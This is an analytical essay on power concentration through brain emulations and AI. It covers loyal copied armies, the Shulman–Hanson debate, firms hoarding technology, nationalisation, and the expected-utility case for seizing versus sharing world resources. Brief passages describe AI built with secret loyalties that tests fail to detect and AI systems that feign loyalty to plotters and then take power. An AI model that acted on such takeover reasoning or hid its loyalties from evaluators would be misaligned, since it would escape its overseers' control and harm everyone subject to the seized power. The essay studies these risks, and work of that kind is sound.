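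Next, the ruler runs the approved version in large numbers. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagined an army, a bureaucracy and a police force made up entirely of copies of the same saved minds, with perhaps one copy to watch each of the other residents. Finally, after a short period of work, the ruler replaces every copy with a fresh one from the same file, which removes any doubts the old copy had begun to develop.

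Shulman thought that a state with such a force would be completely secure against human rebellion. But a copy restored to its saved version forgets whatever it has learned since. This hardly matters for a guard, but a researcher is useful only if knowledge accumulates. To keep that knowledge, the ruler has to save a later version and test its loyalty again. The emulations that improve the emulation software are therefore the hardest to keep resetting, and the loyalty of all the others depends on that software.

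A ruler who copied himself to avoid this problem would get poor subordinates, because each copy would be ambitious enough to seize the world and would remember having been in charge.

### Superorganisms

Shulman used the word "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He argued that competition would favour such groups even if no ruler set out to create them, because they would do more work with the same hardware.

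Part of the gain comes from workers who are never tired. Human productivity varies a lot with sleep, boredom and distraction. The owner of an emulation can save it at its best moment, start a copy from that moment whenever a short task comes up, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for tasks under about an hour. For longer tasks, a copy could first learn the job, and the owner could save that state and use it for each part of the work. This means deleting enormous numbers of short-lived copies, which members of a superorganism would accept, but emulations that cared mainly about themselves would rather escape.

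He expected larger gains from education. An owner could teach a million copies of one person by different methods, keep those that learned best as the starting point for the next round, and delete the rest. The owner could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or surgery. Most alterations would probably leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. A method that works on only one person's brain is worth most to whoever runs many copies of that person. A superorganism could also profit from its improvements without patents, because its members would not copy themselves so much that their wages collapsed.

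Some copied minds might agree to this. Shulman noted that some people, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, care more about the continuation of their memories and character than about the survival of one particular body. To them, being deleted and restarted from last night's file is no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. As Shulman acknowledged, the survey asked only about a successor, not about dying so that a copy of oneself in the next room can carry on. Others might accept deletion for a cause. He suggested that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies took up her commitments.

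Few people need to feel this way, since the owners would copy only those who do. Once wages have fallen to the cost of hardware, a modestly more productive kind of emulation can outbid all the others for computers. Governments could forbid the practice, but a country that did might fall behind one that allowed it. Shulman thought economies might be doubling every few weeks by then, so the country without such rules could gain most of the world's economic and military power. Its population might also tolerate casualties that would deter any other country.

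Shulman concluded that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form. The same incorruptible police could enforce a liberal constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism", and under either they could stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction. Superorganisms with different loyalties could also merge by agreement, with mixed teams of copies inspecting each side. He thought easier singletons would raise the risk that someone with terrible values rules forever, but lower the risk that unrestrained competition among emulations gradually removes everything people value.

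### Hanson's doubts

Hanson had objected to the loyal army before the paper existed. In 2008 comments that he and Yudkowsky later reprinted, he raised his doubts about profit-seeking projects, quarrelling twins and divided ideologues, and added that learning to modify human nature would take time.

These objections are much stronger against a commercial project than against a government that chooses people for their loyalty. Twins are also a poor comparison, because they have decades of separate life in which to fall out, while a copy restored every evening has only a day. Ideologues are a better comparison, because two copies of the same revolutionary could disagree about a question the original never had to face, and restoring them would not give them an answer. Shulman replied that the copies could settle disputes by voting and impose the result by force. They would also know that they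 would face ruinous competition if their alliance broke up.

Hanson gave a fuller answer in a later post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He noted that species and human organisations share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of one brain have much the same values, and so, to a lesser degree, do the members of a team, but nations do not. He thought this was because parts of a large system have to adapt to different circumstances, which shifts their values. Finding and correcting every shift may take a lot of resources, and even perfectly shared values don't guarantee good coordination.

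He also doubted the productivity gains. If one central emulation sends out only short-lived copies, nobody becomes a specialist, because there may be no way to merge what a thousand copies have learned into one mind. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best version for that task. And since evolution has already shaped people to work in loyal teams, making them even more suited to it would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits Shulman wanted with fewer drawbacks. For example, an emulation could agree, before being copied, that each copy would start with certain resources and stop running when it could no longer cover its expenses.

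This is a good argument about which organisations win in a competitive market, where a small inefficiency is fatal. But a ruler with a large lead can tolerate some inefficiency. If his researchers are fifty times as efficient as his rivals', he can give up half of that for loyalty and still be far ahead. He also doesn't need copies that agree about everything. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that emulations can differ in all their other values if each puts the orders of a particular chain of command above its own life. Hanson gives better reasons to doubt that a singleton of this kind would last than to doubt that it could form, because drift would matter more once the copies had to govern a planet and could no longer be reset to the same file every night.

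### The eviction dilemma

Hanson wanted to show that the emulation economy would be an ordinary one, with investors, workers and rent. Shulman challenged this by asking what happens to workers who can't pay the rent. In Hanson's scenario, free emulations rent the bodies or hardware they run on, and an emulation that falls behind on payments loses them and stops running. Shulman imagined a server farm running millions of copies of a woman called Alice, all expert programmers in the same language. When a better language comes along, a new kind of programmer called Bob is cheaper, and all the Alices know that the owner is about to evict them.

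The argument has five steps, of which Shulman numbered the first four:

1. Owners of capital invest where the return is highest, so the most productive emulations become the great majority of the population.
2. Those emulations keep little of the wealth they produce. It goes to the people who paid for the scanning, training and hardware, and the workers stay close to subsistence.
3. The power to act politically or violently depends more on numbers, ability and access to weapons than on legal ownership.
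4. The emulations will therefore expropriate the owners, unless the owners can rely on self-sacrificing obedience, obtained by force or by control of motives.
5. If owners can get such obedience, a leader can get it too, and can use an obedient population to create a singleton by force.

So either human investors lose everything, or emulations are controllable enough for conquest. The third step of this argument is the weakest. Shulman supported it with the claim that most genocides of the past century involved the robbery and murder of a relatively prosperous minority. Even if he was right, his argument depends on how often prosperous minorities suffer this fate, not on how often the victims of genocide were prosperous. Many such minorities have lived for generations among poorer majorities. Hanson had already asked whether Yudkowsky really couldn't imagine a very unequal world in which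 the poor did not immediately exterminate the rich.

In his reply, "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap", Hanson looked for an outcome between the two. He observed that people with ordinary personalities have lived in poor societies that accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of unproductive old people, and that hardly any of those societies were totalitarian. He also listed ways to prevent revolts. Owners could fit bodies with hardware to track and disable them, introduce new versions gradually so that rebels couldn't easily agree on a date, and avoid putting many copies that would become obsolete at the same time on neighbouring machines. They could train each family of copies for several trades, so that the family would survive if it lost one of them. They could choose emulations that had never revolted, even in simulated revolts. They could also let other copies of the same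 mind own the hardware and switch it off.

Shulman agreed that such methods could work and said his point was that they were powerful methods of control. He asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would use them to establish a singleton. Hanson didn't give a probability. He answered that lenders already repossess cars and employers check whether applicants have a peaceful work history, and that neither practice leads to a totalitarian world.

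Hanson's middle case does seem possible, because someone who would submit to eviction might still refuse to invade a neighbour. Most of his methods, such as tracking hardware, staggering versions and scattering copies, make a revolt hard to organise but do nothing to produce willing soldiers. Owners might also win consent, as Hanson suggested, by promising obsolete workers an endless retirement in a slow virtual world. This could take very little computing power. At a thousandth of human speed, a thousand retired generations would need about as much processing as one working generation, plus storage. The retired would have to trust the owners, however, because a year would feel to them like about nine hours, and they could hardly defend themselves.

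The middle case still offers little protection from a leader who wants to conquer. He can leave the programmers alone and build a separate army, and the only one of Hanson's methods he needs for that is the simulated revolts. An owner who can find out which minds never rebel can use the same equipment to find out which minds always fire when ordered. Soldiers would even risk less than workers, since an evicted Alice loses everything, including the other Alices, while a soldier restored from that morning's file loses a day. The history Hanson cites offers little reassurance either. Rome was not totalitarian and kept millions of slaves, yet it conquered the Mediterranean.

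So the fifth step is about right if it means that the tools for producing a docile workforce would also produce an army, but wrong if it means that such a workforce is already an army.

### The same argument about AI

The work that follows is about AI systems, not emulations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dictators need supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but would no longer need them if they had AI that obeyed their commands.

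Forethought draws three dangers from this. Officials could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to a single person. Someone, most likely an executive at an AI company, could build systems with a secret loyalty that tests fail to find and that each generation passes on to the next. Or a few people could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons. Such a plot might not need a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. Once in power, the new ruler could replace even his fellow plotters.

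Forethought does not expect AI to be blindly loyal by default, and thinks there will be pressure to make it obey the law. But it worries that in a crisis, a military might hurriedly buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear instruction about which comes first. Its proposed remedies include buying from several suppliers and preventing any one person from directing enough machines for a coup. For emulations, the equivalent would be an army copied from several people, chosen by institutions that distrust each other.

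Several later writers doubt that the ruler can escape his dependence on people. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, which builds on an article with the security expert Bruce Schneier, Gunitsky argues that the ruler comes to depend instead on the engineers who maintain the machines, whose work he can't judge. In a coup, they could delay an alert by a few hours or let a camera system fail without anyone in the palace noticing. Governments that rent their AI can also lose access to it. In June, an American export-control order led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for everyone until the end of the month. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, adds that AI surveillance shows a ruler what people are doing but doesn't stop them, so he still needs henchmen, who can shirk or defect.

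These replies fit the present better than the world discussed in the 2008 debate. Lian's henchmen are human, and copies are meant to replace them. Gunitsky says that AI will need its engineers "at least for the foreseeable future", and reports that a prominent AI researcher disagreed. Emulation would let a ruler copy the engineer. The ruler would still need someone to tell him whether the copies were loyal, and he couldn't check the answer himself. A traitor in that position would be worse than a treacherous general, because a flaw in one file would be copied into every soldier.

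*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) objects instead that AI systems may make authoritarian states less secure, because these states rely on loyalty, honour and sacrifice, which AI can only simulate. If so, a ruler would have a reason to favour emulations, since a faithful copy of a devoted officer would have the officer's devotion. Forethought raises the related danger that the plotters might win with the help of AI systems that only pretended to be on their side, and then lose power to those systems.

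### Whose self-interest

Hanson wrote that self-interest would discourage devastation, but he didn't say whose self-interest. A ruler's interests partly overlap with the country's as long as he needs its people, because a king who ruins the country loses his taxes and his army. Copied workers would pay the taxes and copied soldiers would fill the army, so the ruler's interests and the country's could stop overlapping entirely.

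Suppose that a war of conquest would destroy half the wealth of a country of 100 million people, and that copied soldiers would let a ruling group of 1,000 keep everything left. The country would be poorer, but if the group's members began with the same share as everyone else, each would end up with 50,000 times as much. If the group already controlled a fifth of the country's wealth, each member would end up with only two and a half times as much, which may not be worth the danger. On material grounds alone, the temptation is greatest for officials who own little of the country they run, as in most democracies. These officials also now face the most people who could refuse to cooperate.

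*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds something similar in a model of AI. A small elite that controls the computers and their supply chain can stay better off than before AI until the machines are almost independent, and people can be better off on average even though most are worse off. National income would therefore be weak evidence of whether a seizure was in the nation's interest.

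Oil states offer a partial precedent. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, compares a government that lives on AI revenue with one that lives on oil and has little reason to look after its citizens. The paper overstates the case by describing most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Both governments spend a good deal on their citizens, probably in part because people can still rebel even if the state doesn't depend on their work for its income. Copied police would weaken that reason for spending too, by making rebellion less of a threat.

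The dangers at home and abroad are therefore connected. Forethought warns that whoever seized the leading country might go on to control the rest of the world. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligent AI arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, and it rests largely on intuition. Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company.

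Foreign powers thus have a stake in whether a leader's soldiers are human, because soldiers who might disobey give the other side some protection. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that countries might benefit from insisting that their adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, because the world avoided nuclear war partly through human control.

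The leader's own officials also have a stake. They would have to approve the scanning, build the server farms and hand over the weapons, and a ruler who no longer needed them could dismiss them or do worse. Forethought argues that even the most powerful people should want safeguards now, while none of them knows who would end up in control. There is some evidence that officials notice such threats. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Officials under watch objected, and local governments began to withdraw it in 2019. But that system was already catching officials, whereas a programme to copy one loyal officer might look harmless to everyone else in the government until the copies were in place.

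## When the leader is a firm

Shulman's national project begins with a government in charge, but Hanson's forecast begins with investors, who might develop emulations first. A firm with the first cost-effective emulations could rent them out or sell them, and selling would spread the technology. It could also build up a lead by keeping them and using them to develop better emulations. Or it could hand them to a government, willingly or not, which would give the lead to a state with an army.

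### Selling or keeping

Hanson expected the firm to sell emulations. In the forecast that he and Yudkowsky later reprinted, a project starts selling once an emulation costs much less than the wages of some profession whose members it can scan. Sales might cause leaks, but Hanson thought the revenue "would likely be irresistible". He had objected to Shulman's growth model because the leader gives up the rent it could charge for every emulation it keeps. He added that if buying from yourself were a big advantage, firms would join large cooperatives and buy everything from one another at cost. In practice, conglomerates usually become more efficient when their owners break them up.

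This is right as accounting. A firm that could rent out a copied engineer for $150,000 a year gives up that income by keeping her in its laboratory. But a steelmaker can sell steel today and make more tomorrow on the same terms, and Shulman thought an emulation firm could not count on that. Patents and trade secrets would not keep the technology exclusive once the firm sold it, and competitors would then enter markets the firm could have had to itself. Even a firm that cared only about money might therefore spend some time improving its emulations before selling any.

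Hanson had described a firm with much the same plan ten days earlier. His imaginary UberTool Corp sells a few minor patents, keeps its main improvements to itself and uses its tools to build better tools, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this could work. He doubted that any set of tools could improve so fast, but did not question that a firm with such tools would keep them secret.

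How much of the technology leaks depends on what the firm sells. Customers can study and copy an emulation if they receive its file, but if they rent it over a network they receive only its work. Shulman pointed out that emulations could write music, books and computer games for sale online, or serve customers by telephone, without their files leaving the firm's machines. A firm that sold only such services could earn an income and keep its monopoly for a while. It would then have to divide its hardware between customers and research.

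### A worked example

Suppose a firm has enough hardware for a million emulations and can make a profit of $100,000 a year on each. If they all spend a year on research instead, they become ten times as efficient, so the same hardware can run ten million. With more of them on the market, the profit on each falls by half. There is a 30% chance that during the year somebody steals the secret, discovers it independently or confiscates it. After two years rivals catch up in any case, and competition removes the profit. The firm wants a 10% return on any money it has to wait a year for.

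If the firm sells its technology now, it makes $100 billion this year and nothing afterwards. If it waits, it makes nothing this year and has a 70% chance of making $500 billion next year, a chance worth $318 billion today. The other two rows assume the firm can rent out its technology over a network without leaks, and that half the researchers would achieve a ninefold gain.

| Course | This year ($ billion) | Next year, at today's value | Total |
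|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the technology now | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Rent out every emulation over a network | 100 | 64 | 164 |
| Keep every emulation for research | 0 | 318 | 318 |
| Rent out half, keep half for research | 50 | 286 | 336 |

Keeping everything is worth more than three times as much as selling, even though the firm bears Hanson's opportunity cost in full. Dividing the hardware is worth slightly more than keeping everything, because the second half of the research staff adds so little. If half the staff produced only a fivefold gain, dividing the hardware would bring in $209 billion, and the firm would do better to keep everything.

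Changing any one of several assumptions can reverse the answer. The firm should sell now if the chance of losing its monopoly during the year is above 78%, if research would make its emulations less than about three times as efficient, or if the profit on each would fall below about $16,000 in the larger market.

Hanson expected fierce competition and many leaks, which favours selling quickly. But he also expected the first improvements to come easily and cut costs by several orders of magnitude, which favours waiting. A firm that believed both might keep its emulations to itself for a few months, make the easy improvements and then sell.

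The example includes only financial incentives. Shulman thought that a chief executive who expected emulations to upset the economic system would have little reason to release them for profit, since the profits might soon be worthless. Secrecy also makes the firm hard to judge from outside, because during the year of waiting, a firm that planned to sell ten million emulations would be doing the same things as one that planned to use them to seize control.

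### Hardware and credit

The firm in the example already owns its computers, but a real firm would have to get them, and Miller thought it would rent. In his post "Billion Dollar Bots", he calculated that a group with $300 million could rent roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand off-peak hours, enough to prove that it had made an emulation. Running a million emulations for a year would take far more computing, and somebody would probably notice.

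In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman described how a firm might get the hardware without alerting a government. It could buy an existing company and sell its emulations' creative work through that company's website, without mentioning who had made it. It could also anonymously approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled server farms, and prove its success by producing a complex original text the moment they asked for one. It might then persuade them, promise them a fortune, blackmail them or threaten them. Such a text would not be proof today, because any chatbot can write one. But emulated writers and programmers would now be much easier to hide, since customers would assume an AI system had done their work.

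A follower could also borrow money to buy hardware. Miller argues that a follower with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed, but this assumes that the leader will leave it something to win, which is the point in dispute. Borrowing also could not make up for a year already lost.

Shulman objected that lenders depend on courts. A firm that borrowed to improve its emulations in-house could promise absurdly high interest, but if it succeeded completely, no court could make it pay, and its creditors would have to rely on its honour. They would be repaid if the firm did moderately well, but might lose their money if it failed or took over the world.

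Investors in AI companies do not seem to worry about this. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt yields about 8.5%. That seems to reflect an ordinary risk of default rather than the risk of lending to a firm that might outgrow the courts. Its larger competitors can also raise money. Moody's put the five biggest data-centre companies' off-balance-sheet commitments at $2.8 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). This supports Miller, at least while nobody expects one company to win everything.

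Relying on rented hardware also makes it harder for a firm to stop selling. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, counts about $800 billion in computing contracts. Together, the five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered. If Anthropic stopped selling and had no other expenses, its savings would cover about fifteen months of these payments. A firm in this position might keep selling simply to pay for its hardware.

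The leading firm would also struggle to hide what it was doing from its suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. They would presumably notice if Anthropic stopped serving customers but kept using all the computers it rents.

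### What AI companies keep for themselves

AI companies, whose software is not copied from a brain, sell access to their models but also keep some of their computing power for their own use. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with at most 27% going to serving customers and at least 66%, or $5.93 billion, going to training, research and its own use of its models. The share for customers had been as high as 44% a year earlier.

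Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing than it had, so Hanson's opportunity cost applied to the computing it kept for itself. It took in almost $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers. At that rate, the computing it kept would have brought in about $40 billion, although prices would surely have fallen long before it sold that much. Much of that computing was an ordinary investment in models that Anthropic meant to sell later, so keeping it is only weak evidence of hoarding.

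Some models never reach customers. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model that seemed stronger than its best public one. The company called it one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release. By May, Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve AI systems, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. This is close to UberTool's plan, except that UberTool sold almost nothing.

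In November, Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarised the report, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Some employees wanted training to stop altogether. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* described a middle course, which would offer limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. OpenAI had already done something similar with its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI then said it would release the model widely but limit those abilities to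 trusted testers at first.

Companies can evidently turn down some revenue. But these debates were about safety, whereas Shulman's firm would hold back to protect a monopoly, which no AI company has. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. If it stopped selling, its customers would go elsewhere. The first firm with emulations would not face that problem, so it would probably sell less readily than AI companies do.

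Shareholders might not be able to force a firm to sell its best product either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders control holds a single share that will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust with no financial stake will be able to elect most of the directors. Founders with that much control could keep their best product in the laboratory for a year, even if their investors wanted to sell it.

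### Nationalisation

Shulman did not expect a government to leave the choice to the firm, because emulations would affect wages, elections and the balance of military power. He thought governments were less likely to knowingly leave such a technology in private hands than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles. If a firm's success became known, he wrote, governments would use national security laws to take the technology.

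One of Hanson's replies is not in the book, but it is still in the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the exchange took place. He wrote that governments leave the development of electronic technology "largely unregulated", so Shulman had to show that emulation would have much stronger effects. Hanson also thought Shulman's talk of extinction mattered only to someone who imagined a war. That does not answer the point about wages, because emulations could put most people out of work without a war.

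The American government has intervened in AI companies without taking them over. In February, the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which can require businesses to accept government contracts, against Anthropic. Fortune called this "a sort of soft nationalization", in an article quoted on SoylentNews. The president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

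In June, the president signed an order asking developers to submit their strongest models for review up to 30 days before release. The review is voluntary, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). The president had dropped an earlier version with a 90-day review after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called him to object. A review before release would also not cover a firm that released nothing. By November the companies were promising the White House to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*.

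Public ownership has gone further than Hanson might have expected. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the federal government's stakes include about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and that the president has reportedly considered one in Nvidia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that leading AI companies give the government 5% of their shares, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of the largest AI companies through a tax paid in stock.

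*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalisation usually begins with such stakes, government contracts, export controls and vetoes, so that for AI it has already begun. This is a very broad use of the word. Shulman's president needs the power to decide whom to scan and what the copies do, which a 5% holding would not give him. But he can stop sales without owning any shares, as happened in June when the export order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models.

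Altman has said that it "might be better" if building AI with general human abilities were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* also quotes Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, warning that companies which took white-collar jobs and refused to help the military would end up nationalised. Outside the industry, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed the idea in June, and Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called for it in October.

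Competition may have kept these companies private. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the Pentagon turned against Anthropic. A government that can buy from a second supplier has little need to seize the first. If only one firm had working emulations, its refusal would matter far more, and the government would be more tempted to take it over. The events of 2026 are therefore weak evidence against Shulman's prediction.

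A firm that feared nationalisation would also have a reason to hide its emulations and improve them for as long as it could, since selling them openly would reveal them to the government. Or it might go to the government early, while it could still bargain over money and over who would choose the people to scan. Unless its owners and computers were spread across several countries, one government could probably take control of the whole project. That government could add a large share of the nation's server farms to it, and the government's leaders would then decide what to do about everyone else.

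## Does sharing or seizure pay the leader more?

A government with the first emulations could grow very rich without conquering anyone. Foreigners would buy what its copied workers made, and it could demand favourable terms or even tribute. Conquest tends to ruin what the conqueror wants, because bombs destroy factories and skilled people flee or stop cooperating. The victor also has to pay for an occupation. This is presumably why Hanson wrote that self-interest would discourage devastation.

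In a later post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson pointed out that most rivalry today takes place under law and property rights, so the winners seldom do others much harm by spending their gains. He hoped that emulation firms would pursue profit and come to depend on one another, each expecting the rest to do likewise. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a related argument in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a project can get rich by theft only if it is better at theft than the rest of the world, and he thought AI looked more suited to production than to war. He thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with taking theirs. This gives a firm more reason to behave well than it gives a state, which already has an army.

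Emulation also changes what a conqueror can use. Suppose a foreign country produces $1 trillion a year, and trade with it is worth $50 billion a year to the leader. If the leader conquers it with ordinary soldiers, output might fall by half, and the leader might take a fifth of what remains, or $100 billion a year. After paying $80 billion a year for the occupation, the leader would keep $20 billion, less than it gained from trade, even before counting the cost of the war.

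Many past conquests were unprofitable because the territory's wealth depended on the inhabitants' skills. That history may be a poor guide to what a leader with emulations would gain, because it could bring its own workers. It would want the land, minerals and energy, which mostly survive a war. To use invented figures, if copied workers could produce $3 trillion a year in the conquered territory and cost $1 trillion a year to run, conquest would bring in $2 trillion a year.

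### The limits of comparative advantage

Economists have a more general argument for trading with the weak. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would. Even a producer that is worse at making everything has a comparative advantage in something, unless its partner is better at everything by exactly the same factor.

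Suppose an emulation controlling a robot can make 100 machine parts or grow 50 sacks of grain in a day, while a human can make one part or grow two sacks. The emulation is far better at both. But in the time each needs to grow a sack, the emulation could make two parts, while the human could make only half a part. If they trade one part for one sack, the human can spend the day growing two sacks and end up with a sack and a part. Working alone, he would need the whole day to make the part and would have no grain. The emulation gets a sack by giving up one part instead of two. Both gain, and they would still gain if the emulation were a million times better at everything.

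This guarantees the human a gain, but not necessarily enough to live on. The example treats the number of emulations as fixed, but an owner with enough hardware can make another. If an emulation costs $2,000 a year to run and does the work of ten people, nobody will pay a human more than $200 a year for the same work. A person who needs $1,000 a year to stay alive would be better off with the $200 than without it, but would still starve. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which is mainly about conscious AI systems, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn that mass copying could push wages this low, and that outdated digital minds might not survive on them either.

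People who owned land or shares could live on the income, and the leader would still have a reason to trade with them. But a seizure would take this property. The theory of comparative advantage compares trade with isolation and leaves out robbery. In the example, the leader trades one part for one sack of the human's grain. If it takes his field and puts an emulation to work there, it gets 50 sacks a day. Whether the seizure is worthwhile depends on what the leader would lose in taking the field.

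### A secure share or a gamble on everything

Suppose the other powers offer the leader a share of all the world's resources, and assume for now that they would keep the deal. The leader can accept or try to seize everything. To compare the two, it needs a utility function *u*, which gives the value it places on any amount of resources. Let *R* be everything, *s* the share on offer and *f* what the leader would have left if it tried and failed. It should prefer seizure if its chance of success is higher than

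*p*\* = [*u*(*sR*) − *u*(*f*)] / [*u*(*R*) − *u*(*f*)].

If utility is linear, every extra unit adds the same value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling adds the same value, so going from half a million units to a million adds only as much as going from one unit to two. The table gives the chance of success above which seizure is the better choice when a million units are at stake.

| Share offered | Linear utility | Logarithmic, 1 unit left after failure | Logarithmic, 1,000 units left after failure |
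|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 83% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 98% |

A leader with logarithmic utility that is sure of getting half of everything should turn down a gamble with a 90% chance of getting all of it and a 10% chance of ruin. Few plans for conquering the world are likely to offer better odds, especially if the victims can retaliate. This is a much better argument for restraint than the one about trade, because it holds even if foreigners have nothing to sell.

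The case for sharing also depends on the offer being generous and failure being terrible. A leader offered 1% should attack if the chance of success is above two in three. A ruler who expected to keep 1,000 units after a failed attempt, perhaps because he had hidden a copy of himself somewhere safe, would turn down the same 1% for a one-in-three chance of success.

The leader acts on its own estimate of its chance of seizing control, which may be wrong. Hanson compared an AI project that announced plans to take over the world to a man who shows that he means to squash an ant and badly underestimates what the ant can do to him. A leader that believes its chance is 96% when it is really 60% will reject half the world and try to seize all of it, when it should have accepted the half.

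### If seizure is certain and free

None of this would deter a leader that is certain to win and would lose nothing by seizing control. No matter how quickly its returns diminish, it would gain more from taking everything than from taking a part, as long as having more is still worth something to it.

Diminishing returns mean that a leader loses little by restraining itself. With logarithmic utility, a leader that could have a million units but settles for half of them loses only 5% of the difference in utility between having one unit and having a million. If it gives away 1% of the total, it loses 0.07%. But a wholly selfish leader has no reason to give up even that much. To share, a leader would need some other motive, such as a scruple or a mild liking for other people, and a weak one might be enough.

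A weak motive to seize control might also be enough. A leader that hardly cares about the second half of the world's resources may still take it because it is slightly afraid of what the owners will do with it. The less a leader wants additional resources, the more its decision depends on how much it fears leaving them to others.

### An island, an elite and an unfriendly AI

Miller's island is the simplest case for killing everyone else. Suppose it has enough food to keep one person alive for a hundred years. Ten people who share it get ten years each, and a sole survivor gets a hundred. If an islander values every year equally, he should fight when his chance of killing all the others is above 10%. But if all ten are equally strong, each has a 10% chance, so on average they gain nothing by fighting to the death, and any injury or spoiled food makes it a loss. The example therefore supports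 killing only for someone much stronger than the others, such as the one islander with a gun, and, as Miller said, only if he doesn't much mind being alone.

Miller then moved from the island to ten billion people sharing the universe's usable energy. That supply is limited too, but the shortage is much less pressing. If everyone alive received an equal share of the sun's output, each person would have more than 2,000 times the energy that all of humanity uses today. Unlike the islander, who kills because he will otherwise go hungry, a person with that much energy would have trouble thinking of ways to use it.

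Shulman's ten thousand North Korean officials could keep everything, share equally, or do something in between. If they kept 99% of the sun's output and divided the rest among everyone else, each outsider would get more than twenty times the energy the whole world uses now. An elite that refused to give up even 1% would probably have some motive other than consumption. Shulman described an elite willing to kill millions of Koreans for its own safety, and such people might not feel safe if every outsider controlled that much energy.

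The elite could solve this by giving outsiders wealth but no control, leaving them disarmed and dependent on the elite's goodwill. That would still be a mild form of seizure. Diminishing returns are a much better reason for a leader to provide for the people he conquers than for him not to conquer them.

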